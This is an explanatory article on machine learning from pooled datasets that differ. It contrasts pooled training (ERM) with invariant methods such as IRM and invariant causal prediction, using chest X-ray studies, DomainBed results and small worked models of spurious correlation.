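# Learning from pooled datasets that differ: shared parameters, dataset-specific parameters and spurious correlations

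## Pooled datasets, and what invariant and spurious mean

Machine-learning models often learn from several datasets at once. For example, a diagnostic model may learn from the X-rays of five hospitals that differ in their patients, machines and record-keeping. The usual method, pooled training, combines all the examples and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that turn an input into a prediction) to minimise the average error over the whole pool. Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Some of the relations a model learns this way hold everywhere, but others hold only in the hospitals that supplied the data, and predictions that rely on them go wrong elsewhere. Researchers who work on pooled data want to distinguish the two kinds of relation and determine which parameters should encode each.

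Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied such a pool, 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three American hospital systems, in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*.

| | Mount Sinai | NIH Clinical Center | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 42,396 | 112,120 | 3,807 |
| Mean age of patients | 63.2 | 46.9 | 49.6 |
| Share with the label "pneumonia" | 34.2% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
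| Patients | mostly inpatients | mix not reported | outpatients |
| Origin of the labels | software that learned from 405 hand-labelled reports | software with hand-written rules | human curators |

Pneumonia is about thirty times as common in the Mount Sinai data as in the other two datasets. This is partly because most of the Mount Sinai images are portable scans, which doctors order for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Mount Sinai's labelling software also used a looser rule than the other two datasets, counting a report as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Zech and colleagues could not say how much of the gap comes from a real difference in illness and how much from the looser rule.

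Equipment varies even within one hospital. Mount Sinai's inpatient wards used Konica Minolta scanners, while its emergency department used Fujifilm scanners, whose images were archived with black and white reversed. Pneumonia rates also differed, at 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The boundaries between datasets are therefore partly a choice, since Mount Sinai's images could be treated as one dataset based on the hospital or as at least two based on how they look.

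### Kinds of shift

Each example has an input x (the image) and a label y. Datasets can differ in how often each label occurs, which inputs occur, and how inputs and labels are related.

A shift in label frequency changes p(y) but not p(x | y), the distribution of inputs given the label. It can still greatly change the probability of a label given the input. Suppose that, at both sites, a certain cloudy patch is twenty times as likely on the X-ray of a patient with pneumonia as on that of a patient without it. At Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate of 34.2%, a patient with the patch has a 91% probability of pneumonia. At the NIH rate of 1.2%, the probability is only 20%.

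An input shift changes p(x) but not p(y | x). Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, compared four large public datasets. In Spain's PadChest, 62.6% of patients are over 65, versus 11.9% in the NIH's ChestX-ray14. If p(y | x) for older patients is the same in both datasets, a model that has learned it correctly would need no correction, though ChestX-ray14 provides far fewer examples of older patients for training.

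A shift in the relation between input and label is awkward because the same input then calls for different answers in different datasets. Under the labelling rules above, for example, an X-ray that led the radiologist to write "possible pneumonia" is positive by Mount Sinai's rule and may be negative by a stricter one. The image alone doesn't determine which answer is correct.

Real pools mix all of these differences, and papers classify them differently. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) defines a "mechanism shift" as a change in p(x | y) and uses it to distinguish core features from spurious ones. A feature is any property of the input that a model can use. It is core if its distribution given the label is the same in training and testing, and spurious if that distribution changes.

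### Shared, invariant and causal

These words are easy to run together, and much confusion follows when people do.

A parameter is shared if the model applies it to every dataset. This is a property of the model, and the engineer chooses it. If an engineer fits a single set of weights to X-rays from three hospitals, every weight is shared, including any weight applied to a hospital's text marker in the corner of the film.

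"Invariant" describes the world. A relation is invariant if it is the same in every dataset, including new ones, and an invariant predictor uses features for which the same final classifier is optimal in every dataset. Barsbey and colleagues define a core feature slightly differently. The cloudy patch meets their definition because it is equally typical of pneumonia at both sites, but the correct probability of pneumonia is 91% at one site and 20% at the other, so no single fixed classifier is best at both. The two definitions agree when each label has the same frequency in every dataset.

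Researchers call a relation spurious when it holds throughout the training data but is not invariant, meaning that it weakens, vanishes or reverses in other data. How different the other data may be is a matter of judgement. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023), in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, count only natural shifts, the kind found in passively collected data, such as a stop sign with chipped edges but not a green one.

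A feature can be invariant without being causal. The cloudy patch on the film is caused by pneumonia rather than a cause of it, but it is still an excellent and stable basis for diagnosis. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) object that authors have come to call a feature "spurious" whenever it correlates with the label without causing it. They note that when the label causes the feature, the correlation is not spurious in the older sense, and they avoid the word.

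A feature can be an effect of the label and still be unstable, however. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a chest tube, and Zech and colleagues note that such tubes often appear in the NIH images with that label. The tube is an effect of the disease, like the cloudy patch, but it is there only if a doctor has already acted. A model that relied on tubes could miss a patient who has just arrived in an emergency department without one. From here on, a spurious feature is one whose relation to the label changes from place to place, as the tube's does, whatever the direction of causation.

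### Subgroups and the average

A subgroup is a set of examples that share a label and another attribute, such as diseased patients from hospital A. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. A high average accuracy can hide a low worst-group accuracy. For example, suppose 90% of the patients X-rayed at hospital A are diseased, but only 10% of those at hospital B. A classifier that labels every patient from A diseased and every patient from B healthy is right 90% of the time overall, but its worst-group accuracy is 0% because it mislabels every healthy patient from A and every diseased patient from B. Another classifier uses only the lungs and is right 84% of the time in every subgroup, so its average accuracy is lower but its worst-group accuracy is 84%.

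| Subgroup | X-rays | Correct, going by hospital | Correct, going by lungs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, diseased | 450 | 450 | 378 |
| A, healthy | 50 | 0 | 42 |
| B, diseased | 50 | 0 | 42 |
| B, healthy | 450 | 450 | 378 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 840 (84%) |

On average accuracy the useless classifier wins by six points. Its worst-group accuracy is zero, against 84% for the one that looks at lungs.

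This is less artificial than it looks. Zech and colleagues scored a rule that ignored the images and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate. On the combined Mount Sinai and NIH test set it reached an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

A network can also fail on subgroups within a single dataset. Rafferty and Rajan's best network for ChestX-ray14 had an overall AUC of 0.921. But averaged over six findings, it correctly ruled out the finding in only 10% of the patients over 65 who did not have it, compared with 72% of those between 40 and 64. Rafferty and Rajan connect such failures to the small number of these patients in the datasets, but that can only be part of the explanation. Patients under 40 make up nearly a third of ChestX-ray14, and the network was right for only 21% of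 those without the finding. In PadChest, it had a lower AUC for women than for men, even though most of the patients are women.

### A model with two features

A very small model is enough to make most of the later arguments exact. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal chance. There are two features:

- the core feature is y plus noise;
- the source feature is β_i times y plus noise, where β_i is a number that depends on the dataset i.

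Both noise terms are normal with variance 1 and independent of each other and of the label. The core feature corresponds to the cloudy patch and the source feature to the chest tube. The source feature is a strong clue to the label where β_i is large, useless where β_i is 0, and misleading where β_i is negative.

Because the noises are independent, the best classifier within a dataset adds the log-odds from each feature, where log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of +1 divided by the probability of −1. For a core feature with value c, the two normal curves centred on +1 and −1 give log-odds of (c + 1)²/2 − (c − 1)²/2, which simplifies to 2c. The same calculation for a source feature with value s gives 2β_i s. The best weights in dataset i are therefore 2 on the core feature and 2β_i on the source feature, and only the source weight varies between datasets.

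A classifier that uses only the core feature is right whenever the noise doesn't flip that feature's sign, which is 84% of the time in every dataset. Here is how it compares with a classifier that uses the best weights for each dataset and one that uses (2, 2), the right weights for β_i = 1, in every dataset.

| β_i | Best weights | Accuracy with best weights | Core feature alone | Weights (2, 2) |
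|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2, 4 | 99% | 84% | 98% |
| 1 | 2, 2 | 92% | 84% | 92% |
| 0 | 2, 0 | 84% | 84% | 76% |
| −1 | 2, −2 | 92% | 84% | 50% |

The source feature helps prediction if β_i is known. When the classifier uses the feature on a dataset where the relation has reversed, its accuracy falls to chance. Pooled training has to give the feature a single weight, however much β_i varies across datasets.

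Rosenfeld and colleagues analyse a more general version of this model, which allows many features of each type, any variances and any label frequency. Their optimal invariant predictor is the classifier that makes the best use of the core features alone. As the table shows, it is not the most accurate classifier inside a given dataset. Unlike the small model, theirs mixes the core and source features together in the input, as happens in an image's pixels, so a network does not receive them as separate columns.

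If every dataset in the pool has the same β_i, the source feature looks exactly like a core feature, and no method could separate the two from these data alone.

### Naming the dataset

All this matters more because models can usually detect which dataset an example came from. In 2011 Torralba and Efros proposed a test called "Name That Dataset", in which a classifier is trained on images from several collections to identify the collection each image came from. If the collections were all fair samples of the visual world, the task should be nearly impossible.

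Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the experiment with three huge and supposedly diverse collections of web images, YFCC, CC and DataComp. Their network named the correct source for 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty researchers who tried the same task averaged 45.4%. When Liu and He split one collection at random into three fake "datasets", accuracy on new images fell to chance, so the network was not just memorising. A network trained only to fill in missing parts of images, without dataset names, also learned features from which a linear classifier could name the source 78.4% of the time.

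Researchers disagree about what the networks detect. Liu and He added noise, blurred the images and jittered the colours, and accuracy stayed above 75%, which they took as evidence that the networks don't rely on superficial traces. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, reply that none of these changes removes the traces of image size. The three collections have different typical resolutions, and shrinking an image to a common size leaves marks that depend on its original size. When they trained networks on those marks alone, by subtracting each image from a shrunk and re-enlarged copy of itself, accuracy rose to 88–89%. Networks trained on real photographs assigned 75–83% of meaningless textures to DataComp when the textures were 100 pixels wide, a common size in that collection. When Saleknia and Sabokrou grouped images by content, without using dataset names,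 the groups matched the sources only 47% of the time.

That last number probably understates the differences in content, because grouping finds the most prominent divisions, which need not follow the sources even where the sources differ. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (Zeng, Yin and Liu, 2024) replaced each image with a machine-written caption. A classifier given only the captions identified the source 64–66% of the time, and captions are unlikely to reveal image size. Content alone therefore seems to identify the source well above chance, and resolution seems to account for much of the rest.

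Networks are even more accurate at identifying the source of X-rays. Zech and colleagues' network correctly identified 99.95% of NIH images as coming from NIH. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, converted four public collections to one format and size, cropped the images to the lungs and blacked out the corners where text markers sit. Their best network still scored about 99%, and it scored 89% when given only the outlines of the organs. Traces of resolution and compression may well explain some of the 99%. They are a weaker explanation for the 89%, although the software that drew the outlines worked from the original images and could have passed on some of their quirks.

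A network's ability to identify the hospital does not prove that a pneumonia classifier uses that information. Using it must also improve predictions on the pool, such as when disease rates differ between hospitals. Pools often meet this condition. *When More is Less* (2023) reports that adding a second hospital's X-rays lowered worst-group accuracy in 43% of the settings tested. When the condition is met, a flexible network can infer the dataset from the image and apply that dataset's own weight, 2β_i, to the source feature, instead of the two-feature model's single compromise weight. Its behaviour is then specific to each dataset even though all its parameters are shared. For an image from a hospital outside the pool, the network has no corresponding β_i and will use that of whichever dataset the image resembles.

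## The case for one model fitted to the whole pool

The simplest way to treat a mixed pool is to ignore which dataset each example came from and fit one model to everything. Defenders of this approach argue that, with enough varied data, plain empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is hard to beat, and that special training objectives add extra work and tuning for little gain. Most of their evidence comes from domain generalisation, where researchers train models on several datasets, called domains, and test them on a dataset the models have not seen. Even *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), which argues for using information about each dataset when predicting, calls the success of pooled training "a persistent puzzle".

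### Why pooling can work

More examples make estimates more precise. In the two-feature model, the core feature multiplied by the label averages 1 in every dataset. A hospital with 100 X-rays can estimate that average with a standard error of 0.1, and five such hospitals can reduce the error to 0.045 by pooling their data. This only works for quantities that are the same at every hospital. For the source feature, pooling gives a precise estimate of the average β_i, which may be wrong for every hospital.

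Averaging can also remove a spurious relation. Suppose β_i is 1 in half the pool and −1 in the other half. A high value of the source feature then occurs as often with label +1 as with label −1, so the best single weight on it is 0, and ERM learns the core-only classifier without any special objective. Relations that all point the same way don't cancel, however much their strengths vary. Even opposing relations may not cancel if the network can recognise which hospital an example came from.

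So the pool needs datasets in which the spurious correlation runs in opposite directions. Colored MNIST is a synthetic benchmark of handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label, with correlations of +90%, +80% and −90% in its three datasets. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods do well on the two positive datasets and badly on the −90% one. Adding a +70% dataset left the gap wide, while adding a −80% dataset narrowed it greatly.

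More data may also help against shortcuts, according to an argument by Qiao and Low (2024) in *Understanding Domain Generalization*. They consider a linear model with far more parameters than examples, which can fit every training label by memorising the examples its main features get wrong. A spurious feature agrees with the true label in a share γ of the examples, and a share η of the recorded labels are wrong. Qiao and Low assume that the core features would separate the classes perfectly if the labels were clean, so a classifier that uses them has to memorise only the wrong labels, a share η. A classifier that uses the spurious feature has to memorise a share (1 − γ)(1 − η) + γη. Over n examples, it therefore has to memorise n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η) more than the classifier that uses the core features.

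When the shortcut agrees with the true label in 90% of 1,000 examples (γ = 0.9), a model that relies on it must memorise 100 more examples than one that relies on the core features. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the difference falls to 50. Memorising takes larger weights, and gradient descent, the usual training procedure, tends towards the solution with the smallest weights. More data therefore favours the core features, while label noise shifts the balance towards the shortcut. In Qiao and Low's simulations, more data reduced the error on every subgroup even when labels were noisy.

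None of this guarantees low error on any particular dataset, because ERM minimizes only the average error. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives an example with two classifiers. The first has 30% error on every dataset. The second has no error on half the datasets and 50% error on the rest, so its average is 25%. ERM selects the second, even though in a two-label task it does no better than chance on half the datasets.

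### DomainBed

By 2020 researchers had proposed dozens of alternatives to ERM, but had tested them on different data, with different networks and different amounts of tuning. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) compared ERM with thirteen alternatives using one procedure, DomainBed. They used seven image benchmarks, each made up of several datasets, and held out one dataset at a time for testing while training on the others. Outside the two digit benchmarks, every method started from the same network, a ResNet-50 already trained on the ImageNet photo collection. Each method got 20 random draws of its hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, such as learning rate or penalty strength. They ran the whole study three times.

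When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings by accuracy on held-out examples from the training datasets, ERM averaged 66.6%. The best alternative, CORAL, which makes the means and covariances of the network's features match across datasets, averaged 67.5%. IRM, which looks for features for which the same classifier is optimal in every dataset, averaged 65.4%. Group DRO, which concentrates on the group where the model does worst, averaged 64.8%. Nearly all of IRM's shortfall comes from one benchmark, DomainNet, where it trailed ERM by seven points.

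ERM also slightly beat the best previously published results on four benchmarks, 81.9% to 81.6%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge that the comparison isn't quite fair, because some of the earlier work used the smaller ResNet-18. Moving from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 added 3.7 points, about four times CORAL's lead over ERM.

### The rule for choosing settings

An engineer who has trained 20 versions of a model must pick one without seeing labels from the new dataset. DomainBed compares three selection rules. The first is to hold out some examples from every training dataset and pick the version that does best on them. The second is to leave out each training dataset in turn and score each version on the one left out. The third is to use examples from the new dataset itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this third rule an "oracle". It is useful for diagnosis but unavailable in practice.

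| Rule | Colored MNIST: ERM | Colored MNIST: IRM | All seven: ERM | All seven: IRM | All seven: CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples | 51.5% | 52.0% | 66.6% | 65.4% | 67.5% |
| Held-out dataset | 36.7% | 40.3% | 63.2% | 62.0% | 65.0% |
| Test data (oracle) | 57.8% | 67.7% | 68.7% | 66.9% | 69.2% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report that no method improved on ERM by a statistically significant amount. They also say that no method beat ERM by more than one point on average under any model-selection rule, although in their own results CORAL leads by 1.8 points when a whole dataset is held out.

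The Colored MNIST columns matter more. IRM beats ERM by almost ten points when the oracle is used to select the model, but by only half a point when held-out examples are used, and then both methods are barely better than guessing. The held-out examples contain the same colour relation as the training examples, so selecting on them favours the version that exploits colour most. The two-feature model has the same problem. Where β_i is 1, using the source feature raises accuracy, so anyone choosing by accuracy on familiar data rejects the robust classifier.

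Holding out a dataset for model selection fails on Colored MNIST for a different reason. There are only three datasets, so holding out one for testing and another for selection leaves one for training. If the training and selection datasets relate colour to the label in opposite ways, a model that has learned nothing will score better in selection than one that has learned colour.

Many of the alternatives reduce to ERM when their penalty is set to zero. A tie with ERM may therefore mean that the objective is useless, or that the selection rule chose a penalty at or near zero. Before DomainBed, the alternatives risked looking better than they were, because researchers could have tuned them using test data, as *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) points out. The paper also warns that pretrained weights can leak information about the test data, so a dataset treated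 as new may not be fully unseen.

### Where the comparison stands now

DomainBed is now dated, but researchers still use its testing procedure. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) applies the same approach to nine methods that combine several kinds of input, and credits DomainBed with showing that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent testing. Pooled training has also improved. ERM++ still minimises the pooled loss, but it first warms up the final classifier and averages the network's parameters. Its developers reported in 2025 that it beat all recent methods on DomainBed. Qiao and Low found that several special objectives, including IRM, resisted label noise in synthetic data but showed no clear advantage over ERM on real data. They conjecture that spurious correlations may harm ERM less in practice.

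The largest recent re-test used data from phone motion sensors rather than photographs. In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, Napoli and Borin (2026) ran 410,400 experiments on models that use these data to infer what a phone's owner is doing, such as walking or climbing stairs. In one half of the study the hidden dataset came from a different collection, and in the other from a different position on the body, such as the shin instead of the waist. They tried twelve alternatives to ERM, including CORAL and group DRO but not IRM. Used alone, none was significantly better than ERM on average in either half, and several were significantly worse across collections. V-REx, which penalises differences in loss between datasets, did 7 points worse than ERM across collections when averaged over all the settings tried.

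Combinations did better. ERM++ with a network that blends learned templates into new filters for each input reached 70.5% across collections, 2.9 points above plain ERM. With self-supervised pretraining added, the gain across body positions was 4.9 points. All ten of the best combinations across collections used the input-dependent filters. ERM can be beaten, but here the most reliable gains came from the architecture and from a better-tuned version of pooled training. The filter templates are all shared parameters, but a network that recombines them for each input can still treat datasets differently.

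Napoli and Borin still had trouble selecting the best version of the model from each training run. They picked a version using only the training collections, then compared it with the best version from the same run. When all three kinds of change were combined, their selection rule captured 53% of the available improvement across collections and only 26% across body positions.

The hospital evidence gives more modest support for pooling itself. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (Burkhart, Solo and colleagues, 2026) used 122,251 intensive-care stays from three American health systems, whose records experts had already mapped to a common format. The models took the first 24 hours of each stay as input and predicted twelve later events, including death and ventilator use. The main model was a transformer, the kind of network used in language models,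 trained to predict the next event in a patient's record.

| Model | Mean AUC, trained at the same site | Gain from pooling all three |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.764 | 0.012 |
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 0.793 | 0.002 |
| Event model, short training | 0.787 | 0.013 |
| Event model, long training | 0.810 | 0.006 |

These gains are small for several times as much data. They were larger where local records were scarce, as expected from the argument about sample size. Burkhart and colleagues also trained a federated model, for which the hospitals exchange model weights instead of records. Models trained only on local records became competitive with it after about 3,000 stays. The researchers suggest that records from other hospitals can be redundant for a given hospital, or even conflict with its own.

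All three test sites were in the pool, so the study measures how pooling affects the sites that contribute data. It doesn't test a fourth hospital or compare ERM with any objective designed to find invariant relations. It does show how much including a site's own data can matter. LightGBM's mean AUC was 0.715 when it was trained at one site and tested at another, about 0.08 lower than when it was trained and tested at the same site or trained on all three sites pooled. A small average gain also doesn't guarantee a gain for every patient group. *When More is Less* found that adding a second hospital's X-rays often lowered worst-group accuracy.

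### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found a regularity that seems to explain why a method with no defence against spurious relations does so well on new data. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and measured each one's accuracy on new examples from the training distribution and on data from a different distribution. They plotted one accuracy against the other on a probit scale, which converts each accuracy to the matching point on a normal curve and so stretches the range near 0% and 100%. The points fell close to a straight line.

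For ImageNet and a later re-collection of it, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation between models (an R² of 0.996). For satellite images from later years, it accounted for 98.4%. The fit was looser for wildlife cameras in new locations, where the line accounted for 88.1% of the variation between pretrained models and 53.6% between models trained from scratch. Models generally lost accuracy on the new data, but those that did better on familiar data also did better on new data. Changing model size, training time or the number of examples moved models along the line without moving them off it, on the image benchmarks where Miller and colleagues tested these changes.

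If this holds generally, spurious correlations can't do much harm. A diagnostic model that gained accuracy from chest tubes should lose it where the tubes are absent, and the models that relied on tubes most should fall in the ranking. The plots mostly show no such fall, which suggests that an engineer can simply maximise ordinary accuracy, as ERM does.

One of the exceptions is Camelyon17, which pools microscope images of tissue, some with tumours, from different hospitals. The test images come from a hospital outside the training data. Among models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Heavy data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) reduced it but did not eliminate it.

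### Whether the benchmarks could have shown any harm

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the line appears because, in most benchmarks, no spurious relation changes enough to hurt a model that uses it. These benchmarks can't reveal the benefit of ignoring spurious relations, so ERM's good results on them are no evidence that such relations are harmless.

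An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states their condition in words: in the new data, the non-causal relation must be reversed, or its signal must be sufficiently weak compared with the noise. The two-feature model shows how weak the signal must be. Suppose several classifiers are trained where β_i is 1, and all have weight 2 on the core feature but different weights w on the source feature. In a dataset with relation β, each is right with probability Φ((2 + wβ)/√(4 + w²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

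| Weight w on the source feature | Familiar data, β = 1 | New data, β = 0.8 | New data, β = 0 | New data, β = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 88% | 83% | 77% |
| 1 | 91% | 89% | 81% | 67% |
| 2 | 92% | 90% | 76% | 50% |

At β = 0.8 the source feature is still spurious, but the accuracies rise together along a line with a positive slope. At β = 0 and β = −1 the order is reversed. The classifier with w = 2 beats the core-only one when (2 + 2β)/√8 exceeds 1, that is, when β is above about 0.41. A spurious relation can therefore lose more than half its strength while models that rely on it still outperform the core-only one.

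Salaudeen and colleagues prove that when the condition holds, a strong positive line should not appear. They audited the standard benchmarks and found that most, including many of the image datasets in DomainBed and WILDS (a collection of real-world shifts), show the line and therefore fail. Colored MNIST passes more or less by construction, because the colour relation reverses. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an account of the work for general readers, reports that they also found worrying spurious relations in Civil Comments, a set of two million online comments. The ICLR 2026 version of *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* recommends basing future tests on natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change how data arise.

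In this audit, a clear line shows that a benchmark fails, but the lack of one doesn't prove that it passes. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation negative. We would expect Camelyon17's scatter if some models relied on a hospital's staining and others did not, but the scatter alone doesn't establish that.

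Even if models with higher accuracy on familiar data are also more accurate on new data across a whole benchmark, the relationship can reverse within parts of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched the new data in widely used benchmarks for subsets with this reversal and found some, sometimes comprising more than half of the test data. Any such search will find a few reversals by chance, so the size of these subsets and the similarity in meaning among their examples are stronger evidence than their existence alone.

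Defenders of ERM can reply that many of the benchmarks criticized by the misspecification argument come from real changes of place and time, such as new camera locations and later satellite images. If harmful reversals seldom turn up there, they may be uncommon. The misspecification argument shows that these benchmarks can't measure the harm, but not that the harm is frequent. The reply seems fair for satellite images, since the new data resemble the old and the model that does better on the old data usually does better on the new.

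Hospitals are a harder case because equipment, treatment and record-keeping can all change at once, and Camelyon17 shows that a high score at familiar hospitals doesn't guarantee a high score at a new one. Even for hospitals, the objection to the benchmarks doesn't show that the alternatives work. Colored MNIST has the required reversal, and IRM clearly beat ERM on it only when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used test data to choose the settings. For a photo classifier that has to handle cartoons, they make the more practical suggestion of collecting and labeling a few cartoons.

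## The case for keeping only relations that hold in every dataset

Pooled training discards the record of which dataset each example came from. Advocates of invariant learning think that record is the most valuable part of the pool, because differences between datasets are evidence about which relations to trust. If a feature predicts the label strongly in one hospital and weakly in another, its relation to the label will probably change again in a third, so a model should not rely on it.

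Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, explain the idea with photographs of cows and camels. Suppose that 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on green pasture, and 90% in another's. Pasture is associated with cows in both collections, so ERM will learn to use it. But the gap between 80% and 90% suggests that pasture is not part of what makes an animal a cow. Shuffling the two collections together destroys that evidence. Splitting the shuffled pool at random can't restore it, because both halves would follow the same distribution.

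Lopez-Paz (2026), a member of that team, has since defended a much broader version in *Against All Likelihood*, arguing that true claims are marked by how stably they hold across circumstances, not by how often they appear. One huge source might repeat that Berlin is the capital of France while newspapers, encyclopedias and teachers all contradict it. The claim may then be the most common one in the pooled text, but a sensible reader still rejects it.

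### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the idea into a statistical procedure. It rests on a property of causes: a quantity depends on its direct causes in the same way whatever happens to the rest of the system. The full set of direct causes should therefore have the same relation to the label in every dataset. The procedure has three steps:

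1. List every subset of the measured variables, including the empty one.
2. Test whether each subset has the same relation to the label in every dataset, and reject it if not. A fast version of the test fits one linear regression to the pool and checks whether the prediction errors have the same mean and variance in each dataset.
3. Keep only the variables that appear in every accepted subset.

A small example shows why the last step is needed. Suppose smoking causes lung damage, and lung damage causes coughing. Damage equals smoking plus noise, coughing equals damage plus noise, and smoking and both noises have variance 1. The aim is to find the causes of damage from two hospitals' records. In one version of the example, smoking varies more at the second hospital, with variance 4. In the other, the second hospital records coughing less precisely, so that its noise has variance 4. With unlimited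 data, the tests give these results:

| Subset | Hospitals differ in smoking | Hospitals differ in recording coughs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rejected: damage has variance 2 and 5 | Accepted: variance 2 in both |
| Smoking | Accepted: weight 1 in both | Accepted: weight 1 in both |
| Coughing | Rejected: weights 2/3 and 5/6 | Rejected: weights 2/3 and 1/3 |
| Smoking and coughing | Accepted: weights 1/2 and 1/2 in both | Rejected: coughing has weight 1/2 and 1/5 |
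| In every accepted subset | Smoking | Nothing |

When the hospitals differ in smoking, the pair "smoking and coughing" passes because the link from damage to coughing is the same at every hospital. Coughing drops out only because smoking also passes on its own.

The procedure limits the probability of including a false cause. An analyst picks an error rate α, say 5%, and uses a test that rejects a truly constant relation with at most that probability. The set of true causes is one of the subsets tested, so it passes with probability at least 95%. When it passes, every variable in the final answer is a true cause, because the answer includes only variables found in every accepted subset. Testing more subsets doesn't weaken this guarantee, since a false cause can enter the answer only if the test wrongly rejects the true set.

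In its main version, the guarantee assumes that the label is a linear function of its causes plus noise, and that the noise is independent of the causes and has the same distribution in every dataset. It also assumes that no hidden factor affects both the label and its causes, and that the datasets don't differ in anything that acts on the label directly. The chest X-ray pool probably violates the last assumption, because Mount Sinai's looser labelling rule changes the label itself. Even the true causes of pneumonia could therefore fail the test.

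The answer can also be empty, as in the right-hand column of the table. The procedure correctly rejected coughing there, but the distribution of damage was the same at both hospitals, so the empty subset was accepted and no variable could appear in every accepted subset. The answer is always empty when there is only one dataset, and it can be empty when two accepted subsets share no variable or when there are too few data to reject anything. An empty answer never breaks the guarantee, because it names no false causes. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, regard this as a serious weakness and say that the answer easily becomes empty when the datasets differ too little.

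Peters and colleagues show that merging datasets gives each test more examples but can reduce, and never increase, the number of causes the method identifies, because merging removes differences that would have ruled out wrong subsets.

The procedure also takes a lot of computation because it searches through subsets of the variables, and twenty variables have 1,048,576 subsets. Peters and colleagues suggest screening out unpromising variables first or capping the number of causes. Gu and colleagues proved that even deciding whether some non-empty subset has the same non-zero linear weights in two datasets is NP-hard. No fast algorithm can therefore solve every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

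### From chosen variables to learned features

An X-ray has far too many pixels for such a search, and no single pixel has a constant relation to pneumonia anyway. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, therefore learns the features instead of selecting them from a list. It treats the model as two parts. A representation φ turns the input into features, and a final classifier w turns the features into a prediction. Writing R_e for the average loss on dataset e, the problem is:

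minimise Σ_e R_e(w ∘ φ) over φ and w,

subject to: for every dataset e, no other classifier on top of φ has a lower loss R_e than w.

The sum rewards accurate predictions, as in ERM. The constraint allows only features for which the same classifier is best in every dataset. For the usual loss functions, if w can be any function, the constraint means that examples with the same feature values have the same average label in every dataset.

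This requirement is less strict than that of invariant causal prediction, which compares the whole distribution of errors. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example with the same chain as smoking, damage and coughing, in which the variance of both the cause and the noise in the label is 10 in one dataset and 20 in the other. Invariant causal prediction rejects the true cause because the errors from predicting with it are larger in the second dataset. IRM can accept it because its best weight is 1 in both. Pooled regression on equal amounts of data from each dataset puts a weight of 15/16 on the effect and 1/16 on the cause.

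The constrained problem is hard to solve because checking each candidate φ means finding the best classifier for every dataset. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty based on the slope of the loss, which changes smoothly. They had first considered using the distance between w and each dataset's best classifier, but that distance grows as φ shrinks an unwanted feature towards zero, because the best classifier then needs an ever larger weight on that feature.

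That left a loophole. If training can adjust both parts, it can halve every feature and double every weight in the classifier. The predictions stay the same, but the penalty falls, and repeating the trick takes it towards zero. Freezing the classifier closes the loophole, and costs little because φ can absorb whatever the classifier would have done. In the practical version, IRMv1, φ is the whole network and outputs a single score, and the classifier is just the number 1:

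minimise Σ_e [ R_e(φ) + λ · (dR_e(w·φ)/dw at w = 1)² ] over φ.

- R_e(φ) is the ordinary loss on dataset e.
- w multiplies every score. Training never changes it from 1.
- The derivative is the rate at which the loss on dataset e would change if w moved slightly away from 1. It is zero when 1 is already the best multiplier for that dataset.
- λ sets how much invariance counts relative to accuracy. At λ = 0 only the ordinary losses remain.

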